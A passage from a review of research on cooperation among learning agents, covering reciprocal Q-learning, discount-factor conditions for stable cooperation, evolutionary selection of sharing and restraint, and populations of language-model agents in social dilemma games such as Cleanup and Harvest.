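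### Cooperating without other players' rewards

All these methods require some information about what others earn, or change an agent's reward to account for it. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) developed a two-player method that uses only the agent's own reward.

The agent learns a Q-function, which estimates its future reward for each combination of its own and its opponent's actions. It also learns to predict how the opponent will respond to each of its actions. It then applies its Q-function with the roles reversed to estimate what it would earn in the opponent's position. Adding this estimate to its own expected reward leads to a cooperative policy, while subtracting it leads to a hostile one.

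This works only if the agent can judge the opponent's interests by its own. The players need the same actions and basic incentives, though their exact payoffs can differ. In these experiments, they could also see the full state of the game and each other's actions.

An agent that always used the cooperative policy was easy to exploit. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it averaged 0.7 against an ordinary selfish learner, which averaged 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore let the agent switch policies:

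1. The agent starts by cooperating.
2. It keeps a running score of how much worse the opponent's actions are for it than a cooperative opponent's would be.
3. When the score passes a threshold, it uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps.
4. It then resets the score and returns to cooperation.

With this rule, the agent and the selfish learner together earned 5.99 per round out of a maximum of 6, compared with 2 for a pair of selfish learners. The method worked even when both agents were still learning.

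The results were less clear in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player game on a 4-by-5 grid. Two selfish learners together scored 14 ± 5. A selfish learner paired with an agent that always cooperated scored 18 ± 5, and one paired with a switching agent scored 16 ± 2. These differences come from five runs and are small compared with the spreads. Switching made the selfish learner clean somewhat more, but it also led to much more firing. Morri and colleagues conclude that retaliation helps less when the main problem is coordination.

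The method was restricted to pairs because, with only two agents, each knows that any defection by another player came from its partner. In a group of five, an agent would need to work out who was free-riding and direct its response at that player.

### When caring about the future is enough

Selfish learners can also sustain cooperation without a special reward or a model of their opponent, if cooperation brings them enough reward later. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived how much weight agents must give to future rewards (their discount factor $\gamma$) to sustain cooperation.

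In the first three rows of the table, a player who cooperates loses $c$ and gives the other player $b$. The last column uses $c = 1$ and $b = 3$, with a benefit of 1 in the poor environment and reputations visible 90% of the time.

| What makes cooperation pay later | Cooperation is stable if | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| The same two players meet again | $\gamma > c/(b-c)$ | $\gamma > 0.5$ |
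| Others see a player's reputation with probability $q$ | $\gamma q > c/b$ | $\gamma > 0.37$ |
| Defection makes the environment poorer | $\gamma > c/(b_{\text{rich}}-b_{\text{poor}})$ | $\gamma > 0.5$ |
| Defection reduces the return on a group's public good | $k < R_{\text{rich}}+\gamma(R_{\text{rich}}-R_{\text{poor}})$ | see below |

The first condition applies to win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates after both players have done the same thing and defects otherwise. Tit-for-tat is not stable under this kind of learning, because a patient learner does better against it by always cooperating and an impatient one by always defecting.

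The third case is the closest to Harvest. Mutual cooperation keeps the environment rich or restores it, while any defection makes it poor in the next round. Agents can sustain cooperation without knowing who defected, because the consequence of defection is a poorer environment.

The last condition shows why cooperation is harder in groups. In it, $k$ is the group size, and $R$ is the factor by which the game multiplies contributions before sharing them equally. The condition also requires $\gamma(R_{\text{rich}}-R_{\text{poor}})$ to be at least 1. In Geng and colleagues' simulations, $R$ was 2.8 in the rich state and 1.2 in the poor one, with $\gamma = 0.999$. With these values, cooperation is stable in groups of up to four.

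Agents in Cleanup and Harvest typically use a discount factor of 0.99, but they may still fall short of these thresholds. Geng and colleagues' agents face the consequences in the next round, whereas patches and rivers change over many steps. If the response to a player's behaviour takes more than about 70 steps, the effective discount factor falls below the 0.5 needed in the first example.

Even when cooperation is stable, agents may not reach it, because defection can be stable too. In the simulations of repeated meetings and changing environments, agents started out defecting and stopped partly because of chance variation in their experience. In a separate test, smaller batches of experience increased that variation, so agents stopped defecting sooner, while large batches kept them defecting.

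Geng and colleagues also found that learners can cooperate because they explore too little. Even in a one-shot game where defection always earns a higher reward, learners that start with high expectations can keep overestimating the value of cooperating. If a cooperator gives up 1 unit of reward to give another agent 2, this can happen when agents choose at random less than about 29% of the time. More exploration makes the cooperation disappear, so a cooperative outcome alone does not show that cooperation is in the learner's interest.

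### What selection could do to an imposed rule

The agents in *SocialJax* cannot stop sharing. If their ratio were a heritable trait, the outcome would depend on what counted as fitness.

In the coin game with five players and a ratio of 0.5, each player learns from a third of its own payoff and a sixth of each co-player's. Everyone learns to contribute and earns 2. If fitness is based on the coins that players receive directly from the game, a mutant with a ratio of 0 learns to keep its coin and earns 2.6. Under random matchmaking, free-riders average 0.6 more than contributors, however common free-riders are. Selection would therefore reduce sharing until players no longer contributed.

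If players actually transfer their payoffs and fitness is measured afterwards, contributing gives them an advantage of about 0.07, so selection favours it. But this protects cooperation only if the transfers are compulsory. A mutant that keeps its coin, refuses to share and still receives the others' transfers ends up with about 3.7 instead of 2. Voluntary transfers are therefore another public good, and selection favours players that don't contribute to it.

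Guilt has a similar weakness. An agent without guilt can eat the apples that guilty co-players make possible, so it probably gets a higher return than they do. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as exploitable and leave open whether inequity aversion could evolve.

Reciprocity has a better chance because it can raise an agent's own return. In Morri and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, a switching agent eventually earned about 3 per round with a selfish learner, while two selfish learners earned 1 each. If these payoffs carried over to a population, switching agents would do better on average than selfish ones. But each selfish learner kept facing the same opponent, so it had time to learn that defection brought retaliation. With random matchmaking, a selfish learner would seldom meet a switching agent while there were few of them, and it might never learn to cooperate with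 them.

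## Selection among foragers and language-model agents

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents played fixed episodes, and every extra apple raised an agent's fitness. Other researchers have tried selection in worlds that never reset and on agents built from language models. Some of those populations also depleted their resources or ended up free-riding, but others became more cooperative as the members with the highest rewards multiplied.

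### Foragers that reproduce where they stand

In Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), up to 1,000 foragers share a grid of 400 by 200 cells for a million steps. As in Harvest, food grows back mostly next to other food. Each forager has a small neural network with memory, whose weights change only by mutation when a parent passes them to its offspring.

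The foragers receive no reward. Each starts with the maximum energy of 3, loses 0.025 per step and gains 1 from each piece of food. Whenever a forager has kept its energy above a threshold for 140 steps, it produces one offspring on the same cell. A forager dies after 200 steps with too little energy, or at the age of 650.

Greedy behavior gives a smaller reproductive advantage under these rules than it did for Wang and colleagues' agents. One piece of food lasts 40 steps, and a forager whose energy is already above the threshold gains no extra offspring by eating faster. No forager lives long enough to have more than four offspring.

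Even so, three of the five runs collapsed. In one surviving run, food declined sharply as the population grew, and then two types of forager coexisted. Travellers moved in nearly straight lines and ate whatever they came across, while the others stayed beside a patch, ate occasionally and let it regrow. In the other surviving run, travellers dominated and almost no patches remained.

The travellers could survive because food in this world, unlike in Harvest, can grow without any neighbouring food. Each cell has a 0.00005 chance per step of growing food this way, which adds up to about four pieces per step over the whole map. That is enough to feed at most 160 foragers, however badly they deplete the patches.

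Hamon and colleagues measured restraint by testing 50 foragers from the end of the first surviving run, each alone in small worlds where food did not regrow. Nine were significantly less likely to eat the food in view when it was abundant. At a 5% significance level, two or three could differ by chance, so restraint had probably evolved, but only in a minority. When the researchers allowed reproduction in these tests, consumption per forager rose as offspring appeared. The group's eating later slowed again, and many foragers stayed near food without eating it.

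### Does birth near a parent create assortment?

If offspring start on their parent's cell and inherit its habits, restrained foragers should be more likely to have restrained neighbours. Suppose a forager leaves one piece of food, which lets three more grow, and then shares those three equally with four neighbours. The forager loses 0.4 pieces overall and its neighbours gain 2.4 between them, so by Hamilton's rule restraint spreads if $r$ is above 1/6. One offspring among the four neighbours is enough, because $r$ is then 1/4 if the other three are random members of the population. With 11 neighbours, the forager would need at least four offspring among them.

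How long relatives stay together depends on how they move. A traveller can cross about 140 cells between births, so it scatters its offspring, while a forager that stays beside a patch may have its descendants all around it. Restraint and assortment could therefore evolve together. But the descendants also compete for food from the same patch, which could cancel the benefit. This should be less of a problem while the population still has room to grow.

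Hamon and colleagues did not measure relatedness and leave kin selection to future work. Offspring appeared next to their parents in every run, including the three that collapsed and the one in which restraint was rare, so local reproduction was not enough by itself. It may also have been unnecessary, because a forager that has a patch mostly to itself benefits from its own restraint, as did the single agent that Perolat and colleagues put on a small map. Placing each newborn on a random cell would test whether restraint depends on relatives living close together.

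### Evolution inside one forager

In Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis's *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem* (2024), each forager has a private pool of 30 neural networks and does not reproduce. At every step, it uses one network to decide how to forage and updates that network's score with the reward it receives. A mutated blend of two high-scoring networks then replaces the worst in the pool. Networks never pass from one forager to another, so the process is a way for each forager to learn, and assortment has no effect on it.

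The shared stock starts at 500 units per forager and grows by 0.5% per step. A forager uses 2 units of energy per step and can gather up to 5. At the start, the stock grows by 2.5 units per forager per step, enough for moderate foragers to live on indefinitely. If everyone gathers 5 units at every step, the stock runs out after about 139 steps.

Groups of ten foragers learned to be greedy, used up the stock and died. A forager living alone usually did the same, so competition cannot fully explain the result. The foragers were networks that saw only the current state of the world and learned from immediate reward.

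Payne and colleagues then gave the networks a memory of the last 25 observations. Foragers living alone often learned to gather less as the stock fell, and survived. Groups of ten also cut back, but too late, and foragers survived all 3,000 steps in only 14% of runs. In an earlier study of the same problem, which updated the networks between lifetimes instead of at every step, a single forager also began to gather moderately after dying a few times, but a group did not.

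### Users who copy better-paid peers

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each have an AI assistant play games for them. Each user chooses one of three language models and one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. Collective users prompt the model for a strategy that is, for example, altruistic or prosocial, and Selfish users prompt it for one that is opportunistic or self-interested. The model describes a strategy in words and then turns it into a short program. The program can respond to how many others cooperated in earlier rounds, but it has no information about which ones did.

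Each generation has four steps:

1. The system forms random groups until every user has played four games of 20 rounds.
2. Each user compares payoffs with one random peer and may copy that peer's model and attitude. Copying is more likely the more the peer earned by comparison.
3. Each user's model and attitude each have a 0.25% chance of mutating.
4. Users who changed model or attitude draw a new program from those written for their new combination.

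The public goods game is the coin game with a doubled pot, played in groups of 4 or 64. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows from what they leave, and an intensive harvester takes twice as much as a restrained one. The table shows averages at the end of 100 simulations, each lasting 2,000 generations. Welfare efficiency is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

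| Game | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In groups of 64, Selfish users took over and welfare collapsed in all three games. Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection probably protected cooperation in the smaller groups. When groups have only four members, some will contain only Collective users by chance. If those groups earn enough, the Collective attitude can spread even though Collective users usually do worse in mixed groups.

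### Was it group selection?

In the public goods game, a player who always contributes earns 0.5 less per round than one who never contributes, averaged over random groups of four. That average includes the groups in which everyone contributes, so lucky groupings don't make up the difference. When Willis and colleagues raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which averages out much of the luck in who meets whom, the Collective share stayed at 40%.

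That share is also below 50%, the average that random copying would produce because mutation pushes users towards both attitudes equally. Selection therefore worked against the Collective prompt even in groups of four. When Willis and colleagues made copying four times as sensitive to payoffs, the share fell to 18%. The question for this game is therefore why selection against the Collective prompt was so much weaker in small groups.

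The cost of contributing seems unlikely to explain the difference between small and large groups. A contributor gets back half a coin in a group of four but only 1/32 of a coin in a group of 64, so the net cost per round rises from 0.5 to 0.97 coins. But copying depends on payoffs rescaled to the range a player could earn, which is wider in large groups. After rescaling, the contributor's disadvantage is 0.25 in the small group and 0.33 in the large one. Either disadvantage would reduce players who always contribute to about 2% of the population, and only mutation would keep them from disappearing.

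Conditional strategies explain the difference better. In groups of four playing 20 rounds, players who contribute only as long as everyone else contributes earn more than free-riders once they make up about 30% of the population. In groups of 64, they need to make up about 95%, because a single free-rider ends cooperation for the whole group.

The actual programs were often more forgiving. Typical Collective programs from Claude and GPT behaved much like a player that keeps contributing if at least one of three others did, while Gemini's were closer to requiring all three. Tolerance keeps cooperation going in a large group, but it also means a free-rider draws no response from the others, since one player out of 64 barely changes the count they see.

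In the common-pool game, by contrast, players do give up much less by showing restraint when the group is small. The table shows total payoffs over 20 rounds in a group of four if nobody changes their behaviour.

| Restrained co-players | A restrained player earns | An intensive player earns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 46 |
| 2 | 23 | 12 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 0 | 3.1 | 4 |

A lone intensive harvester gains only 6, because it depends on the stock it depletes. If someone else is already harvesting intensively, a player loses almost half its payoff by joining in. In a group of 64, a lone intensive harvester earns about 79 instead of 40, and intensive harvesting gives a higher payoff whatever the others do.

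With random groups of four, copying by payoff would therefore keep about 84% of players restrained, as long as the restrained share started above roughly 15%. This requires neither conditional strategies nor assortment. In any mixed group, intensive players earn twice as much as restrained ones, but the groups they join earn much less overall. The payoffs in this game can be described equally well as group selection or as a smaller payoff loss from restraint.

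Yet restraint did not depend on the Collective prompt. When copying was four times as sensitive to payoffs, efficiency in groups of four rose to 94%, even though only 12% of users had Collective prompts. Most users had switched to Gemini's Selfish programs, which harvested sustainably in small groups.

These explanations could be tested separately. Multiplying the pot by half the group size would return half of each contributed coin to its contributor, whatever the group size. If groups of 64 still collapsed, the cost of contributing would not be the reason. Playing only one round would remove any chance to respond to what others do.

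### Mechanisms that make cooperation pay

Selection had the opposite effect in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Six language models played four social dilemmas for two or three players, with instructions to maximise their own points. The researchers then added one of several mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
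- **Mediation:** a player can hand its decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knows.
- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but can see a new partner's history.

Tewolde and colleagues measured the models' payoffs in every possible match-up and used those payoffs to simulate selection for 1,000 steps. A model's share of the population grew when it earned more than average. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

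| Mechanism | Average payoff before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A simple contract can reverse the direction of selection by changing the payoffs. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing. If both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that player 2, cooperating always earns 2 and defecting always earns 1. Copying the highest-earning players then spreads cooperation, even without assortment.

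Each agent proposed a contract or mediator, and the group voted on the proposals. Once a contract took effect, an agent could not keep the benefits and refuse to pay, as it could with voluntary transfers.

These mechanisms do not guarantee cooperation, however. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four make full cooperation a possible equilibrium, but universal defection remains one too. Reputation raised the average payoff only to between 0.23 and 0.32, and its effect under selection is unknown because the selection method needed payoffs from fixed match-ups. The simulation also chose only among the six original models, so no new strategy could appear and exploit the others. The games had at most three players, so it remains unclear whether these mechanisms would have produced cooperation in Willis and colleagues' groups of 64.

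### Cooperative strategies in pairs

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found that cooperation often survived selection even without contracts or mediators. Four language models wrote Aggressive, Cooperative and Neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For each model and prompt style, a population of 12 agents then went through a Moran process, in which agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied and each copy replaces another agent. The process ends when all 12 have the same attitude.

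When the population started with four agents of each attitude, Cooperative won most often for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and Neutral for the other two. Aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs, less than the 33% that random copying would give.

Every match had only two players and lasted 1,000 rounds, so cooperative strategies had plenty of time to retaliate. With GPT-5.4 Mini's standard prompt, two Cooperative agents each earned 3 per round when matched. An Aggressive agent earned only 1.08 against a Cooperative one, hardly more than the 1.02 it earned against another Aggressive agent. A few Cooperative agents could therefore do well from their matches with each other, even under random matching.

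Willis and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 Mini, whose Selfish programs made up 65% of the population in the public goods game with groups of 64. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the selection method explains why the two studies' results conflict. The number of players in a game may matter more than either, because players in an anonymous group of 64 cannot target retaliation at a defector.

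Starting conditions and mistakes also affected the outcome. When eight of the 12 agents started as Aggressive and each action had a 10% chance of flipping, Aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs, depending on the combination. Random copying would have produced a takeover in 67% of runs. Only three of the 12 combinations exceeded that rate, so the takeovers in the other nine are not evidence of selection for aggression.

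### Change without selection

The effect of random copying is easy to calculate when agents inherit a fixed label such as Aggressive, but harder when a language model writes each new strategy, because the rewriting itself may push the population in one direction.

In Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), 12 agents played a game in which one player gives resources to another, who receives twice the amount. Donors could see how recipients had behaved earlier, and no two agents met twice. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate, while those built on GPT-4o became less trusting.

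Agents with good reputations may have earned more, which would have let selection spread generous strategies. But Claude might also write a more cooperative strategy whenever it reads an earlier one, regardless of which agents survive. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

An arithmetic experiment shows how large such an effect might be. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents used the same language model with different prompts. Agents lost money for wrong answers in one market and paid for each token (a piece of text) they produced in the other. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of a successful agent's prompt. In a neutral condition, the researchers removed two random agents each round and copied random survivors.

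| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% |

Compared with the neutral condition, fines raised accuracy by 27 points and token charges lowered it by 57. Without that comparison, fines would appear to have raised accuracy by 57 points and token charges to have lowered it by 27. Agents in the neutral condition also used more tokens per task by the end, 383 compared with 310, although nothing rewarded them for using more.

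These estimates are rough. Neither rise in the neutral condition was statistically significant across ten runs. Agents in that condition were also replaced more than twice as often as those in the market with fines, so there were more chances for rewriting to change the prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues still found significant differences in final accuracy between each market and the neutral condition.

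A neutral version of Vallinder and Hughes's game would keep six random agents instead of the six richest. If Claude's agents still became more generous, the rewriting would explain at least part of the increase. Wang and colleagues' experiment would need a version that copies agents at random, because copying can change what a population learns even when it does not favour high returns.

### Frontier models in the orchard

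Language-model agents can also learn to free-ride without selection. In the *OpenSocialJax* experiments, Guo and colleagues had agents play five trials on the same map and carry short notes from one trial to the next. The models' weights did not change, and no model replaced another.

In the cleaning game, some agents concluded from a successful trial that they could leave cleaning the river to others. One wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Agents saw only their own rewards, so they could easily overlook how much of their harvest depended on cleaning. The number of cleaners can fall because of free-riding or because a team is specialising. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept both total cleaning and returns high, but both declined for four of the eight models, including GPT-6-Sol.

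The orchard also survived longest with Claude Opus 5.5 agents. They worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow, and their orchard lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of them concluded that restraint did not benefit them because others stripped the patches anyway.

Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In the cleaning game, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one. But Claude earned far less than it did with four copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most from the mixed team. Selection based on returns in such teams would probably favour the models that left the cleaning to Claude.

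In the harvest game, Claude soon stopped leaving apples to regrow. It wrote in its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others." The mixed team stripped the orchard as fast as teams made up of any of the other four models.

### One program for all ten players

In Víctor Gallego's *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, an automated search solved Cleanup, but the players could not act independently. One language model wrote a single Python program that controlled all ten players and could see the whole map. A second model, acting as a researcher, repeatedly changed the first model's instructions and tools, keeping only changes that improved a score for the whole group.

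The score was the group's total reward in some runs and the worst-off player's reward in others. The table gives averages for programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In this version, each cleaning shot subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward, so a player can finish below zero.

| | Group total per episode | Equality | Worst-off player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed starting point | 1,930 | 0.17 | −159 |
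| Search for the highest total | 3,200 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Search for the best worst-off result | 3,160 | 0.98 | 290 |

When the search optimized for total reward, it produced fixed roles, with some players cleaning throughout the episode at their own expense. Players took turns cleaning only when the search optimized for the worst-off player's reward, and this happened in three of four runs. In the fourth, all the players switched between cleaning and picking together.

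A rota needs only each player's number and the clock. For example, the program could divide the episode into blocks of 50 steps and send three players to the river in each block, moving one place along the list of players each time. Over 1,000 steps, each player would clean for 300.

A selfish player would do better by skipping its turn, but the program does not allow this. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* therefore describes the result as joint optimisation rather than an equilibrium among self-interested players. The search also scores only whole groups, as Wang and colleagues' selection of shared reward networks did. Central control was not enough to solve the game, since the hand-designed starting point also used one program for everyone and earned much less. Gallego leaves mixed teams, whose players run different programs, to future work.
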